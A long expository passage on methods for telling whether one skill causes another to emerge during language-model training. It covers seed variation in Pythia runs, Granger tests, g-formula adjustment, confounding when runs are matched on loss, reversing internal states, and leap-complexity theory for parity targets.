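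Skills can appear in a stable order across models even when their timing varies a lot. Baherwani and colleagues, who had found this variation for copying, tested three other skills in the same fifty Pythia runs: completing a word seen earlier in the text (such as following "atten" with "tion"), continuing a numbered list, and working out that when John gives something away in a story about John and Mary, Mary receives it. Larger models acquired these skills sooner on average. Completing a repeated word came early even in small models, but in models with around 124 million parameters, most seeds often still lacked the John-and-Mary skill at the end of training.

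For these skills too, imposing later attention patterns on the checkpoint just before the jump recovered most of the missing performance. The team chose which heads to change by testing each one separately and measuring how much more probable the correct token became. They left out heads that had only shifted attention towards the first token, since this shift is common and has little to do with the task.

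The result is good evidence that, at least for that prompt, the rest of the network at the earlier checkpoint could already turn the right attention pattern into the right answer. This narrows down what was missing before the sudden jump.

The recovery is much weaker evidence that the earlier checkpoint was close to having the skill. In the John-and-Mary example, one head gave a lot of weight to "John" before the jump and most of its weight to "Mary" afterwards. Imposing the later pattern therefore supplies the choice of name, which is most of the problem. The team also chose the 16 heads for their effect on the same prompt that they used to show the recovery. Testing the heads on different prompts from those used to choose them would be more convincing.

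Patching also can't show whether an earlier skill, such as copying, helped the model learn the right attention pattern, because the model isn't trained afterward.

Baherwani and colleagues intervened during training in their artificial puzzles. In a harder version, each output digit depended on eight of the 16 inputs, and a transformer made almost no progress in 10,000 steps. When they biased its attention towards the right inputs, it learned the task in under 1,000. The obstacle here was clearly finding the relevant inputs. But the researchers directed the transformer to those inputs themselves, so the result doesn't show whether a network that had learned one pattern on its own would find the next one faster.

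The researchers also trained some language models with 160 million parameters on artificial data before any ordinary text. Some models started with nested brackets, others started with grids of cells that change according to fixed rules, and a third group went straight to text. Across four seeds, both kinds of practice made models learn to complete repeated words sooner, even after counting the extra training. Neither consistently helped with numbered lists. The researchers warn that four seeds are very few for skills whose timing varies so much. Each kind of practice may also teach several things at once, so it is hard to tell which one made the difference.

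### Using seeds as a test

The variation between seeds could be useful. Take many runs of the same model, with the same size, data and settings, and note when each one acquires skills A and B. If A helps bring about B, then runs that acquire A early should tend to acquire B early as well. If the two skills merely differ in difficulty, A should still come first, but a run that is early with one need not be early with the other. In these invented runs, A precedes B every time:

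| Seed | Onset of A | Onset of B, if linked | Onset of B, if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 6,100 | 7,600 |
| 2 | 2,500 | 6,400 | 6,100 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 7,000 | 6,700 |
| 4 | 3,500 | 7,600 | 7,900 |
| 5 | 4,000 | 7,900 | 6,700 |

B appears at step 7,000 on average in both columns, so a chart of average onsets would look the same for both. But the correlation between the onsets of A and B is 0.99 in the linked case and exactly zero in the other.

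A correlation like this would be better evidence than order alone, but still not proof. Some seeds may give a network a start that helps it learn everything earlier. Experimenters could test for this with a third skill that has no plausible connection to A. If its onset correlates with A's as strongly as B's does, the seed is probably speeding up learning in general, though adjusting for shared causes in this way has its own pitfalls. The seed also affects the order of the data, so text useful for both skills might happen to appear early in a run.

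The lack of a correlation wouldn't rule out causation either. If B needs A but usually has to wait for more data, as in the earlier example with two requirements, small differences in when A appears won't change when B does. Skills may also compete. Zhao and colleagues suggest that small models have too little capacity for everything in their training data, so learning one skill may leave less room for another. This competition could cancel out any help A gives B, or make B appear later when A appears earlier.

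A correlation between onsets is hard to establish with few seeds. To be statistically significant at the 5% level, it has to exceed 0.99 with three seeds, about 0.63 with ten, and 0.22 with 80. The onsets also have to vary between seeds by more than the gap between checkpoints, and those of many early changes in language models hardly vary at all.

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, tracked attention heads that attend to the previous token, which copying relies on, in nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes. The heads formed in different layers but at nearly the same time. The curves tracking their formation rose sharply between about steps 500 and 2,000, and those for two seeds of the same size had an average correlation of 0.99. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) likewise found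 little difference between three seeds. In that paper, the batch size and the length of the training texts predicted when induction heads would form, which suggests that such settings affect the timing far more than the random seed does.

Van der Wal and colleagues used statistics of the model's weights to divide each training run into phases. At 160 million parameters, every run left the first phase at step 2,000, regardless of seed. The team warns that early transitions like this one may vary too little across seeds to show how they relate to the formation of particular circuits, and that researchers may have to intervene in training instead.

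The onset of other skills varies a great deal from seed to seed. *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) measured how many steps a network took to learn an artificial task. Among runs that differed only in their seed, the standard deviation was between 22% and 71% of the average. Onsets also vary widely in the copying task that Baherwani and colleagues used. The seed test is therefore more promising for skills like these than for the first attention heads to form.

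### How close existing studies come

Nobody seems to have published this test for two skills in a language model, but several studies include parts of it. *Start Making Sense(s)* followed two skills through nine seeds of the smallest Pythia model. One was telling apart the senses of an ambiguous word, as in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". The other was preferring the usual word order, as in "wooden beam" over "beam wooden". Scores on the two rose together, and the word-order score predicted success with ambiguous words much better than the number of training steps did.

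However, that analysis pooled all the checkpoints, so the two skills could be associated only because both change during training. Similarly, a child's height and vocabulary both increase with age, even if tall children learn words no sooner than short ones. The analysis accounted for differences in average level between seeds, but it did not test whether seeds that acquired one skill earlier also acquired the other earlier. Both skills also changed sharply by step 2,000 in all nine runs, which leaves little variation in timing to compare.

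Zhao and colleagues used many seeds but measured only one skill at a time, and they measured final performance instead of when the skill appeared. In one experiment, they trained 80 small transformers to turn statements such as "My unicorn does move" into questions. With some mixtures of training data, most runs ended up applying the correct grammatical rule either almost always or almost never. They also trained 200 models of each size to add long numbers, and the results split similarly at many sizes. If they had measured a second skill in each run, they could have tested whether the runs that learned one were more likely to learn the other. This version of the test takes far fewer resources because it doesn't need intermediate checkpoints.

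*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) comes closest to comparing timing run by run. It looked at an early signal that precedes a new capability in 80 runs. The signal came at a median of 84% of the way through the time the capability took to emerge, and always between 74% and 90%. The researchers fixed this rule before trying it on five new runs, and it held in all five.

But the 80 runs had different settings, and the time to emergence varied threefold among them. Halving either the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the gap between the signal and the capability. Slower settings delay both events, so pooling fast and slow runs produces a strong correlation even if there is none among runs with the same settings. The signal may predict the capability very well for this reason. To learn whether the signal influences the capability, researchers would have to compare runs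 with the same settings and see whether the capability still appears unusually early when the signal does.

The same caution applies to model size. Larger models tend to acquire every skill sooner, so any correlation has to be calculated among runs of the same size. Baherwani and colleagues already have the onsets of four skills in the same fifty runs, ten at each size, so they could calculate these correlations without training more models. Ten runs are enough to detect only a strong link at any one size, though consistent results at all five sizes would be more persuasive. When runs are ranked by how early they acquired a skill, those that never acquired it could be tied for last.

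Repeated training runs are harder to study in larger models. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) followed three models of about a billion parameters, each trained once, with the caveat that its findings describe those particular runs. Van der Wal and colleagues mention a set of ten 7-billion-parameter models trained with different seeds, with 21 checkpoints examined, but the set's checkpoints were not public in 2025. Outside researchers could therefore compare the order of skills between models of that size, but could not check whether a run that learned one skill early also learned the next one early.

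## Shared causes and intermediate steps that change during training

Repeated runs with identical settings are scarce, so researchers often compare models that differ in many ways, or successive checkpoints of a single run, and try to adjust statistically for other influences. If they leave out a factor that affects two skills, the skills may look causally linked when they aren't. Adjusting for the wrong factor can also hide a real effect or produce a false one.

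### Factors that affect every skill

The number of training tokens is the most obvious shared cause, since a model improves at almost everything as it sees more text. Model size is another. The data mixture can teach two skills at once, and the learning rate, which developers usually lower during training, affects all skills.

The learning rate can explain patterns that seem to have a more interesting cause. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) tests a score for predicting how much a small disturbance at one point in training will change the model's later updates. Across ten checkpoints from one run, the score had a correlation of 0.64 with the eventual size of the difference, while the learning rate alone had a correlation of 0.98. After adjustment for the learning rate and update size, the score was still associated with how much the disturbance grew, but with only ten checkpoints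 this result fell just short of statistical significance.

General competence may also be a shared cause. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) found three factors in 29 models, though the three were correlated. The largest, comprehension, had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of model size, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026).

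A factor of this kind summarises correlations and need not be a cause. If arithmetic, coding and comprehension each helped a model learn the other two, scores on all three would rise together, and the analysis could still find one general factor.

Benchmark scores are correlated partly because newer models are better at everything. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) removed this trend from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks by measuring how far each model scored above or below what was expected for its release date. The average correlation between benchmarks fell only from 0.82 to 0.71. The strongest remaining correlation, 0.90, was between school mathematics problems and programming. One skill may help with the other, but developers who invest in one may also invest in the other, and adjusting for release date does not remove that effect.

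### Two rising curves

Any two skills that improve steadily during training will be strongly correlated across checkpoints. In this invented run, neither skill affects the other:

| Step | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill A | 10% | 22% | 28% | 40% | 46% |
| Skill B | 5% | 13% | 21% | 25% | 29% |

The scores for skills A and B have a correlation of 0.98. A common remedy is differencing, which compares the changes from one checkpoint to the next instead of the scores themselves. Skill A gains 12, 6, 12 and 6 points, while skill B gains 8, 8, 4 and 4. The correlation between these gains is exactly zero.

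Differencing removes a steady trend but not a shared cause that acts suddenly. Suppose the learning rate drops at step 5,000, and over the next thousand steps A gains 30 points and B gains 20. Adding this one checkpoint raises the correlation between the gains from zero to 0.91, although neither skill affects the other. Differencing also makes measurement error more of a problem, because a real gain of two points is hard to see when each score can be off by three.

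*Why Does Train-Validation Separation Emerge?* (2026), a study of fine-tuning, takes several precautions against these errors. It calculates each correlation within a single run and then averages over runs. It repeats the calculation after removing straight-line, curved and logarithmic trends, and again using changes over about one pass through the data. It also counts runs, not checkpoints, as independent evidence. If a correlation is positive in 90 out of 90 runs, it is very likely positive in at least 96% of all such runs. Ninety checkpoints from one run would not justify that conclusion, because almost all of each checkpoint's weights carry over from the one before.

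Granger tests go a step further by using the order of events. The economist Clive Granger proposed that one series of measurements "causes" another if its past helps predict the other's future. *Granger Causal Interaction Skill Chains* (2023) describes the test as a comparison between two predictions. For skills A and B, with scores $a_t$ and $b_t$ at checkpoint $t$, a simple version is

$$b_t = c + \sum_{i=1}^{w} \beta_i b_{t-i} + e_t$$

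$$b_t = c + \sum_{i=1}^{w} \beta_i b_{t-i} + \sum_{i=1}^{w} \gamma_i a_{t-i} + e_t$$

The first equation predicts B's score from its own previous $w$ scores, and the second also uses A's. The weights $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are fitted separately for each equation, $c$ is a constant, and $e_t$ is the error. If the second equation predicts significantly better, A "Granger-causes" B.

This comparison solves part of the problem with rising curves, because B's own history already predicts that B will keep rising. But a shared cause can affect one skill sooner than the other. Suppose developers switch to a better data mixture at step 3,000, which improves A within 500 steps and B within 2,000. A's recent rise will then help predict B's, so A will pass the test even if it has no effect on B. *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025) cites Pearl's objection that Granger causality describes only association,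 so it cannot predict the effect of an intervention. Researchers could add the data mixture to both equations, but this works only for shared causes they know about and have measured.

How researchers process the data can also change which of two measurements seems to come first. *Spectral Edge Dynamics of Training Trajectories* (2026) compared a model's loss on held-out text with a statistic calculated from the model's recent weight changes. The statistic trailed the loss with a window of 10 recent measurements but led it with a window of 30. With a window of 20, the statistic Granger-caused the loss, and the loss did not significantly Granger-cause the statistic. The order can change because a longer window includes more of the past.

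Causation is also hard to establish because a skill usually appears only once in a training run. Economists can watch interest rates and unemployment rise and fall many times, but a single run has one onset of A and one of B. Hundreds of checkpoints before and after those onsets add little information about whether learning A caused B to appear.

### A causal chain from a leaderboard

*Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2025) uses the scores of over 1,500 models on six benchmarks to try to work out how capabilities affect each other. The scores come from a public leaderboard, and most of the models are fine-tuned versions of a few pretrained base models. A good base model raises all the scores of the models derived from it, so Jin and colleagues treated the base model as a shared cause and analysed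 the models derived from each base model separately. This removes the effects of size, pretraining data and number of pretraining tokens, which are the same for all models with the same base.

Their method assumes that benchmark scores are weighted sums of three underlying capabilities, which form a chain:

$$z_1 = e_1, \qquad z_2 = w_{21} z_1 + e_2, \qquad z_3 = w_{31} z_1 + w_{32} z_2 + e_3$$

Each capability $z$ depends on the ones before it and on a separate influence $e$, such as fine-tuning aimed at that capability. The weights $w$ give the strength of each link and can differ between families. For each family, a standard algorithm finds three influences that are as statistically independent as possible. Jin and colleagues then look for one set of capabilities that fits all the families. They infer the direction of the links from this search, because a wrong order should not fit several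 families at once.

The fit was best for models based on two versions of Llama and two of Qwen. The first capability mostly reflected broad tests of reasoning and knowledge. The second was closest to IFEval, which tests whether answers follow formatting instructions, and the third was almost identical to a test of hard mathematics problems. Jin and colleagues conclude that general problem-solving supports instruction-following, which in turn supports mathematics. The link from instruction-following to mathematics had a weight of about 0.3 for the Llama families and 0.5 to 0.6 for the Qwen families.

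They also fine-tuned several base models directly on IFEval, which allows a rough check on that link. Multiplying the gain in IFEval by the fitted weight gives the gain in mathematics that the chain would lead one to expect:

| Base model | Gain in IFEval | Weight | Expected gain in mathematics | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 38 points | 0.27 | about 10 points | 0 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17 points | 0.59 | about 10 points | 5 points |
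| Qwen2.5-14B | 19 points | 0.54 | about 10 points | 3 points |

Mathematics improved in both Qwen models, though by half the expected amount or less, and did not improve in the Llama model. In Gemma-2-9B, which was not part of the chain, IFEval rose by 47 points and mathematics fell by one. The comparison is approximate because the instruction-following capability isn't identical to the IFEval score. Mathematics scores have a weight of 0.77 in that capability, compared with 0.93 for IFEval, so part of its link to mathematics may arise because the same scores are used to measure both. Training on IFEval may also teach the formats in that test more than it teaches general instruction-following.

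Analyzing one base model at a time does not remove other shared causes. For example, a developer with a large, carefully filtered fine-tuning set will probably improve both instruction-following and mathematics, whichever base model they start from. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a causal link between every pair of capabilities, which is restrictive because two capabilities could be correlated without a causal link.

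They also found that the first capability in the chain depended on which models they included. When they added two more base models, that capability became a trade-off between general reasoning and more specialised skills, though the link from instruction-following to mathematics remained. When they removed fine-tuned models that scored worse than their base, the chain kept its overall pattern but fitted less well. In a separate analysis of school subjects, the method placed college mathematics before elementary and high-school mathematics, which would be hard to believe if the links showed the order in which models learn.

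The leaderboard contains finished models, so the chain describes how fine-tuned versions of a model differ. It does not show which skill came first during pretraining, when the base models acquired most of their general ability.

Jin and colleagues also estimated the effect of fine-tuning as a whole, using a standard formula for adjusting for a shared cause:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(T)] = \sum_x \mathbb{E}[Y \mid T, x]\, P(x)$$

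$Y$ is a benchmark score, $T$ is whether developers fine-tuned the model, and $x$ is the amount of pretraining computation. The formula compares fine-tuned models with others at each level of computation, then averages the differences, weighting each level by how common it is. Computation is continuous, so in practice the sum is an integral. By this estimate, fine-tuning raised IFEval scores by 14 points and mathematics scores by almost 4, and lowered scores on one test of general knowledge by 4. Jin and colleagues warn that the estimate is causal only if developers' choices are unrelated to how much a model would benefit. If developers picked Qwen models for mathematics because those models respond well to mathematical training, the estimate would be wrong.

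### Early mathematics in children

Developmental psychologists face the same difficulty, but they can sometimes check a correlation against a randomised trial. Children who are good at mathematics before they start school tend to be good at it years later. Early skills might help children learn later ones, or both might result from lasting differences in general ability, personality, family and neighbourhood.

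Bailey, Duncan and colleagues (2018), in *Risky Business*, used a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 42 schools to either a new preschool mathematics curriculum or their usual teaching. They first looked only at children who had the usual teaching. After adjustment for earlier achievement and family background, children who scored one standard deviation higher at the end of preschool scored over 0.40 standard deviations higher in fifth grade, when they were about eleven.

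The new curriculum raised scores by 0.63 standard deviations at the end of preschool. To compare the trial's results with the estimate from correlations, Bailey and colleagues scaled up all the trial's effects as if this first gain had been a full standard deviation. A year later the scaled effect was 0.46, close to the estimate from correlations. By fourth grade it was 0.08 on one test and −0.02 on another, and in fifth grade it was 0.14, not statistically distinguishable from zero. The correlations had overestimated the lasting effect, even though the researchers had adjusted for many other factors.

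A second check used a national survey rather than a trial. If early mathematics skills help children mainly by preparing them for harder mathematics, they should predict later mathematics much better than later reading. In the survey, they predicted both about equally well after first grade. The equivalent check in a neural network compares two linked skills with a third that should be unrelated.

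Bailey and colleagues then considered a model in which an unmeasured, stable factor affects a child's scores every year, and each year's skill also affects the next year's. Across several datasets, an average of 35% of a gain in one year carried over to the next. The estimate from three trials of early mathematics teaching was 44%. At those rates, 4% to 9% of an early gain remains after three years. The stable factor explains why the ranking of children hardly changes even though the effect of extra teaching fades.

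Early skills could still be necessary despite these results. Nearly all children learn to count, so those who missed the new curriculum soon caught up on the basics. Counting could be a prerequisite for multiplication even if learning it early makes no lasting difference. Similarly, installing a skill early in a neural network may not help if the next skill also requires more data. Bailey and others turn to randomised trials again in *Using experimental variation to examine the (co-)development of cognitive and social-emotional skills* (Hart, Botvin and colleagues, 2026) because, they write, the field has struggled to establish causal effects.

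### Matching runs on loss

Comparing runs with the same training loss can give the wrong answer about skill A's effect, even when A is assigned at random, because A may itself lower the loss. The purpose of matching on loss is to remove differences in overall competence, since loss reflects how well a model predicts text in general.

In the following invented experiment, researchers install A in a random half of the runs. Half of the runs also happen to have good data, which the researchers don't know. Midway through training, a run has low loss if it has A, good data or both. The table covers two possibilities for a later skill, B:

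| Skill A | Hidden data quality | Mid-training loss | B, if it depends only on data quality | B, if it depends only on low loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Good | Low | Appears | Appears |
| Present | Poor | Low | Does not appear | Appears |
| Absent | Good | Low | Appears | Appears |
| Absent | Poor | High | Does not appear | Does not appear |

Each row describes a quarter of the runs. If B depends only on data quality, it appears in 50% of the runs with A and 50% of the runs without, so A has no effect. Among the runs with low loss, however, B appears in 50% of those with A and 100% of those without, so A seems to hinder B even though it has no effect. This happens because a run without A could reach low loss only with good data, while a run with A didn't need good data. Matching on loss therefore creates a link between A and poor data that is absent from the full set of runs. Statisticians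 call loss a collider here because two causes affect it.

If B depends only on low loss, A has a large effect on B, which appears in all the runs with A and in half of those without. Loss is then a mediator, a state through which one skill affects another. Among low-loss runs, however, B always appears, with or without A, so comparing only those runs shows no effect of A. The high-loss runs can't be compared this way because none of them has A.

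In both cases, the researchers would get the right answer by comparing the two random halves and ignoring the loss. They would want to match on data quality, since it influences B and A doesn't affect it, but they can't observe it.

Training loss and overall weight size probably don't capture every difference between runs that affects their later training. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) selected 114 checkpoints from groups with similar loss and weight size. Each checkpoint then trained further, three times with a brief increase in weight decay (a pressure that shrinks the weights) and three times without. After 500 steps, about 93% of the variation in how the checkpoints responded to the increase came from differences between the checkpoints rather than chance. This share fell to 50–60% over longer periods, mostly because chance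 differences between the continued runs grew.

### When later training depends on earlier results

Matching on loss is harder to avoid when developers change training in response to it. Loss is then a shared cause of later training and later skills, but it is also a result of earlier training. The epidemiologist James Robins developed the g-formula in 1986 for a medical version of this problem. Workers who become ill may leave a hazardous job, which reduces their later exposure. A simple comparison can then make long exposure look safe, because only healthy workers stayed that long.

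Suppose developers can give a model practice at some skill in two stages. With practice in the first stage, 80% of runs have low loss midway through training, compared with 40% without. The developers then give more practice to 90% of the runs with high loss but only 10% of those with low loss. The later skill, B, depends on the midway loss and on practice in the second stage:

| Midway loss | B appears with practice in the second stage | B appears without it |
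|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 80% |
| High | 60% | 30% |

Practice helps at both levels of loss. But B appears in 69% of the runs that happened to get practice in both stages and 73% of the runs that got none, which makes practice look harmful. Most of the runs with two rounds of practice got the second because they were struggling. Comparing runs at the same loss shows that the second round helps, but it leaves out the benefit of the first round, which worked by lowering the loss.

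For two stages, the g-formula is

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(a_1, a_2)] = \sum_{l} \mathbb{E}[Y \mid a_1, l, a_2]\, P(l \mid a_1)$$

Here $a_1$ and $a_2$ indicate whether the model gets practice in each stage, $l$ is the midway loss and $Y$ is whether B appears. The formula weights the success rate at each level of loss by how common that level would be after the chosen first stage. The ordinary adjustment formula instead uses how common each level is overall, $P(l)$, which leaves out the effect of practice on loss.

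If every run gets practice in both stages, 80% reach low loss, so B appears in 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84% of runs. If no run gets any practice, 40% reach low loss, so B appears in 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 30% = 50%. Practice raises the success rate by 34 percentage points. The formula would also give the right answers in both loss-matching examples, where the only treatment was whether a run had A.

With $K$ stages, the same calculation runs through the whole history of training:

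$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(a_1, \ldots, a_K)] = \sum_{l_1, \ldots, l_{K-1}} \mathbb{E}[Y \mid a_1, \ldots, a_K, l_1, \ldots, l_{K-1}] \prod_{k=1}^{K-1} P(l_k \mid a_1, \ldots, a_k, l_1, \ldots, l_{k-1})$$

Researchers start with the first treatment and work out how likely each result is. For each result, they apply the next planned treatment and repeat the calculation through the last stage. They then average the final outcome over all the paths training could have taken. If they also have relevant measurements of the model from before the first stage, they average over those too.

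The formula is reliable only if the measurements include everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. This condition holds in the practice example because the developers based their choice only on the loss. It would fail if they had also given practice to models that seemed promising for reasons nobody recorded. The formula also requires that every treatment in the plan was tried after each kind of history the plan could produce. If developers never gave extra practice to low-loss runs, there would be no data on its effect in those runs.

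The number of possible training histories also grows quickly with the number of stages. With one yes-or-no treatment and one yes-or-no measurement at each of ten stages, there are 2²⁰ possible histories, or about a million, while a public suite may have ten comparable runs. Researchers have to fill the gaps with a statistical model, so their conclusions depend heavily on its assumptions.

The g-formula is much better suited to estimating the effects of training decisions than the effects of skills. A developer's decision to change the data may depend on a few recorded numbers. But whether a model acquires copying by step 2,000 depends on its weights and all the data it has been trained on, which may also affect later skills directly. Adjusting for a short list of measurements is unlikely to remove this confounding.

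Tyler VanderWeele and Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen extended the g-formula in 2017 to estimate how much of an effect passes through a mediator that changes over time. Applied to the practice example, their method would keep practice in both stages but assign each run a midway loss drawn at random from the levels seen in runs without early practice. B would then appear in 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 60% = 72% of runs. So 12 of the 34 points come from the lower midway loss, and the other 22 come from other effects of practice. This split also assumes that nothing unmeasured affects both the midway loss and B. Unmeasured differences in data quality would violate that assumption, even if they left the estimate of the total effect correct.

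### A state whose effect reverses

A mediator's effect can change during training, and one internal state in the Pythia models goes from harmful to essential. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) studies the John-and-Mary skill. In one prompt, Mary and John go to the store, and the text ends after "John gave a drink to". The model should continue with Mary, whose name appears once, rather than John, whose name appears twice.

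Pythia models get worse at choosing the correct name before they get better. At step 2,000, the 160-million-parameter model preferred the correct name in 32% of prompts, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Its loss on ordinary text fell steadily over the same period, so it did not reveal the problem. All nine other runs that Dahiya and Blondin tested at this size had a similar dip.

To find out what was going on, they disrupted the model's internal state at the second "John", in three of its twelve layers, and measured how much it preferred the correct name. The measure is the difference between the scores that the model gives the two names before it turns them into probabilities. A positive number means that it prefers the correct name:

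| Checkpoint | Normal model | State disrupted | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 2,000 | −0.75 | +0.20 | +0.95 |
| End of training | +3.79 | −0.33 | −4.12 |

At step 2,000, the model did better without the information in this state, but by the end of training it depended on that information. These figures come from replacing the state with one from a similar prompt that had a different second name. Random numbers of the same overall size gave almost identical results, so the change came from losing the original information, not from adding a new name. Disrupting the first "John", "Mary" or a nearby control word produced no such reversal.

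Dahiya and Blondin attribute the reversal to two mechanisms that develop at different times. At step 2,000, a group of attention heads already copied the repeated name towards the output. Switching the name these heads were reading shifted their contribution to the new name. In the finished model, another head lowers the score of the repeated name. This head gave less than 1% of its attention to the second "John" at step 2,000 and 85% at step 3,000. When the researchers put the finished version of this one head into the early model, accuracy rose from 32% to 69%.

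The same reversal also appeared in two GPT-2 models and an OLMo model, where information about the repeated name was harmful early and useful later, although the effect in the early OLMo checkpoint was small. In a task about comparing years, disrupting one state slightly improved performance at step 1,000 but harmed it by the end of training. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) provides a weaker hint of a reversal. It measured the effect of editing a readable internal state at eight checkpoints in each of six models. Only five of the 48 effects stood out from those of random edits, and about two would be expected to do so by chance. Four of the five were negative and came at step 1,000 or 2,000, while the positive one came at step 8,000.

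Pooling checkpoints to estimate a single effect for such a state can therefore be badly misleading. The average of +0.95 and −4.12 is about −1.6, which makes disrupting the state look harmful throughout training, although it helps early on. A g-formula analysis can account for this only if researchers estimate the effect separately at different stages and have enough runs to do so.

It isn't clear whether copying helped suppression develop. Suppressing the repeated name may have helped little until copying had made that name a likely mistake. The training data might instead favour learning copying first for unrelated reasons. All of these experiments were test-time interventions, and Dahiya and Blondin note that distinguishing the two explanations would require changing how copying develops during training and measuring the effect on suppression.

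### Copying heads that come and go

The parts of the network that perform a skill can change as well. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* searched for induction heads separately at ten checkpoints in each of three models. It compared the heads found when copying first appeared with those found at the end. The overlap (the number of heads in both groups divided by the number in either) was 0.33 in Pythia and OLMo and 0.29 in OLMoE. If each group had four heads, an overlap of one third would mean that only two were the same.

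In OLMo, the overlap was low only because new heads joined, and none dropped out. OLMoE, however, lost its strongest early heads. Two heads at first attended to the right token over 150 times as much as to an average token, but by the end of training, one attended to it only three times as much and the other no more than average. Some heads that stop copying develop other functions, which matters for later claims about learning from examples.

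A head that no longer looks like an induction head may still help with copying. In the study, some heads that had lost the induction pattern now attended mainly to the first token of the text, and disabling them made no difference. Others had switched to detecting repeated tokens. These still contributed, because detecting an earlier occurrence of a token is one of the steps in copying. The copying mechanism may therefore have changed less than an overlap of one third suggests.

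To keep a model from copying at any point in training, researchers would need to discourage the attention pattern used for copying in every head, or keep searching for new copying heads as training continues. They can't just block the heads that copy in the finished model, because other heads may do the copying early on and new ones may take over later.

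## Simple learning problems where the dependence can be proved

In a language model, blocking one skill nearly always disturbs others. Researchers can avoid this by using invented tasks, where they know which inputs each skill uses and can delete one skill's data without changing anything else. For some of these tasks, they have proved that a network learns a complicated pattern much sooner if the data also contains simpler ones.

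### The staircase

Suppose each input is a list of $d$ numbers, each of which is +1 or −1 at random. A parity term is the product of a few of these numbers. The term $x_1x_2$ is +1 if the two numbers are equal and −1 if they differ, and a longer term is +1 whenever it contains an even number of −1s. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, compare two targets for a network to learn:

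$$\text{staircase:}\quad x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3 + x_1x_2x_3x_4$$

$$\text{lone term:}\quad x_1x_2x_3x_4$$

Both depend on the same four numbers, and the network has to find out which four. In principle, a few dozen examples are enough to identify the lone term, because there are about 3.9 million ways to choose four numbers out of 100 and each example rules out roughly half of the remaining wrong choices. But gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, makes small weight changes rather than testing each combination, and with the lone term hardly any small change reduces the error at first.

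### How one term makes the next easier to learn

Each hidden unit in the network multiplies the inputs by its weights, adds up the results and applies a curved function to the total. The weights start at around $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.1 if $d$ is 100. If the target is the lone term, $x_1$ is useless for predicting the answer by itself, because $x_2x_3x_4$ is as likely to be −1 as +1. It helps only in combination with the other three numbers. The average push that training gives its weight, $w_1$, is therefore roughly proportional to the product of the other three weights:

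$$\text{push on } w_1 \;\propto\; w_2\,w_3\,w_4 \approx 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001$$

In the staircase, the first term, $x_1$, predicts part of the answer on its own, so $w_1$ gets a push of about 1 from the start. The term $x_1x_2$ gives $w_2$ a push proportional to $w_1$, which becomes strong once $w_1$ has grown. Similarly, $x_1x_2x_3$ gives $w_3$ a push proportional to $w_1w_2$, and the last term gives $w_4$ a push proportional to $w_1w_2w_3$.

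A weak push is a serious problem because training is noisy. Each step in this set-up uses one new example, which also moves the weights in a more or less random direction. Abbe and colleagues compare the steady push with this noise in a rough calculation. With a step size of 0.0001, a push of 0.001 needs a million steps to add 0.1 to a weight, which doubles it. The random movements partly cancel out, but over a million steps they also come to about 0.1. With a step size ten times as large, the steady push would need only 100,000 steps to add 0.1, but by then the noise would have reached about 0.3, three times as much.

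The staircase allows a much larger step size. At 0.01, $w_1$ grows to about 1 in 100 steps, while the noise adds only about 0.1. The other weights then grow one after another, each in a similar number of steps.

### Leap complexity

Abbe and colleagues use a measure called leap complexity to extend this comparison to other targets. To calculate it, list a target's terms in some order and count how many new numbers each term introduces. The largest count is the biggest leap in that order. The leap complexity is the smallest value that any order can achieve:

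$$\text{Leap} = \min_{\text{orders}}\; \max_i \; \bigl| S_i \setminus (S_1 \cup \dots \cup S_{i-1}) \bigr|$$

Here $S_i$ is the set of numbers in the $i$-th term, and the vertical bars count those that have not appeared in an earlier term. A network should need about $d^{\,\text{Leap}-1}$ training steps, or about $d$ if the leap is 1. These figures ignore constants and logarithmic factors:

| Target | Leap | Steps | Steps if $d$ = 100 |
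|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3 + x_1x_2x_3x_4$ | 1 | $d$ | 100 |
| $x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3x_4$ | 2 | $d$ | 100 |
| $x_1 + x_1x_2x_3x_4$ | 3 | $d^2$ | 10,000 |
| $x_1x_2x_3x_4$ | 4 | $d^3$ | 1,000,000 |

Deleting the three short terms from the staircase is an exact data ablation because it removes only their contribution to the answers. The inputs, the network and the four-way term stay the same. The short terms help because they make it easier to find the four numbers that matter. They carry no information about the value of the four-way term, since someone who knows $x_1$, $x_1x_2$ and $x_1x_2x_3$ still has only an even chance of guessing $x_1x_2x_3x_4$.

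Deleting any one of the three short terms makes little difference, because the leap only rises from 1 to 2, which slows learning by at most some logarithmic factors. But deleting all three makes learning about 10,000 times slower. Experimenters who removed one simple skill at a time could therefore conclude that none of the skills mattered.

Whether the shorter terms are prerequisites or facilitators depends on how long training lasts. In a run of a few thousand steps, the network learns the four-way term only if it has some of the shorter ones. In a run of several million steps, it should learn the four-way term even without them, but more slowly.

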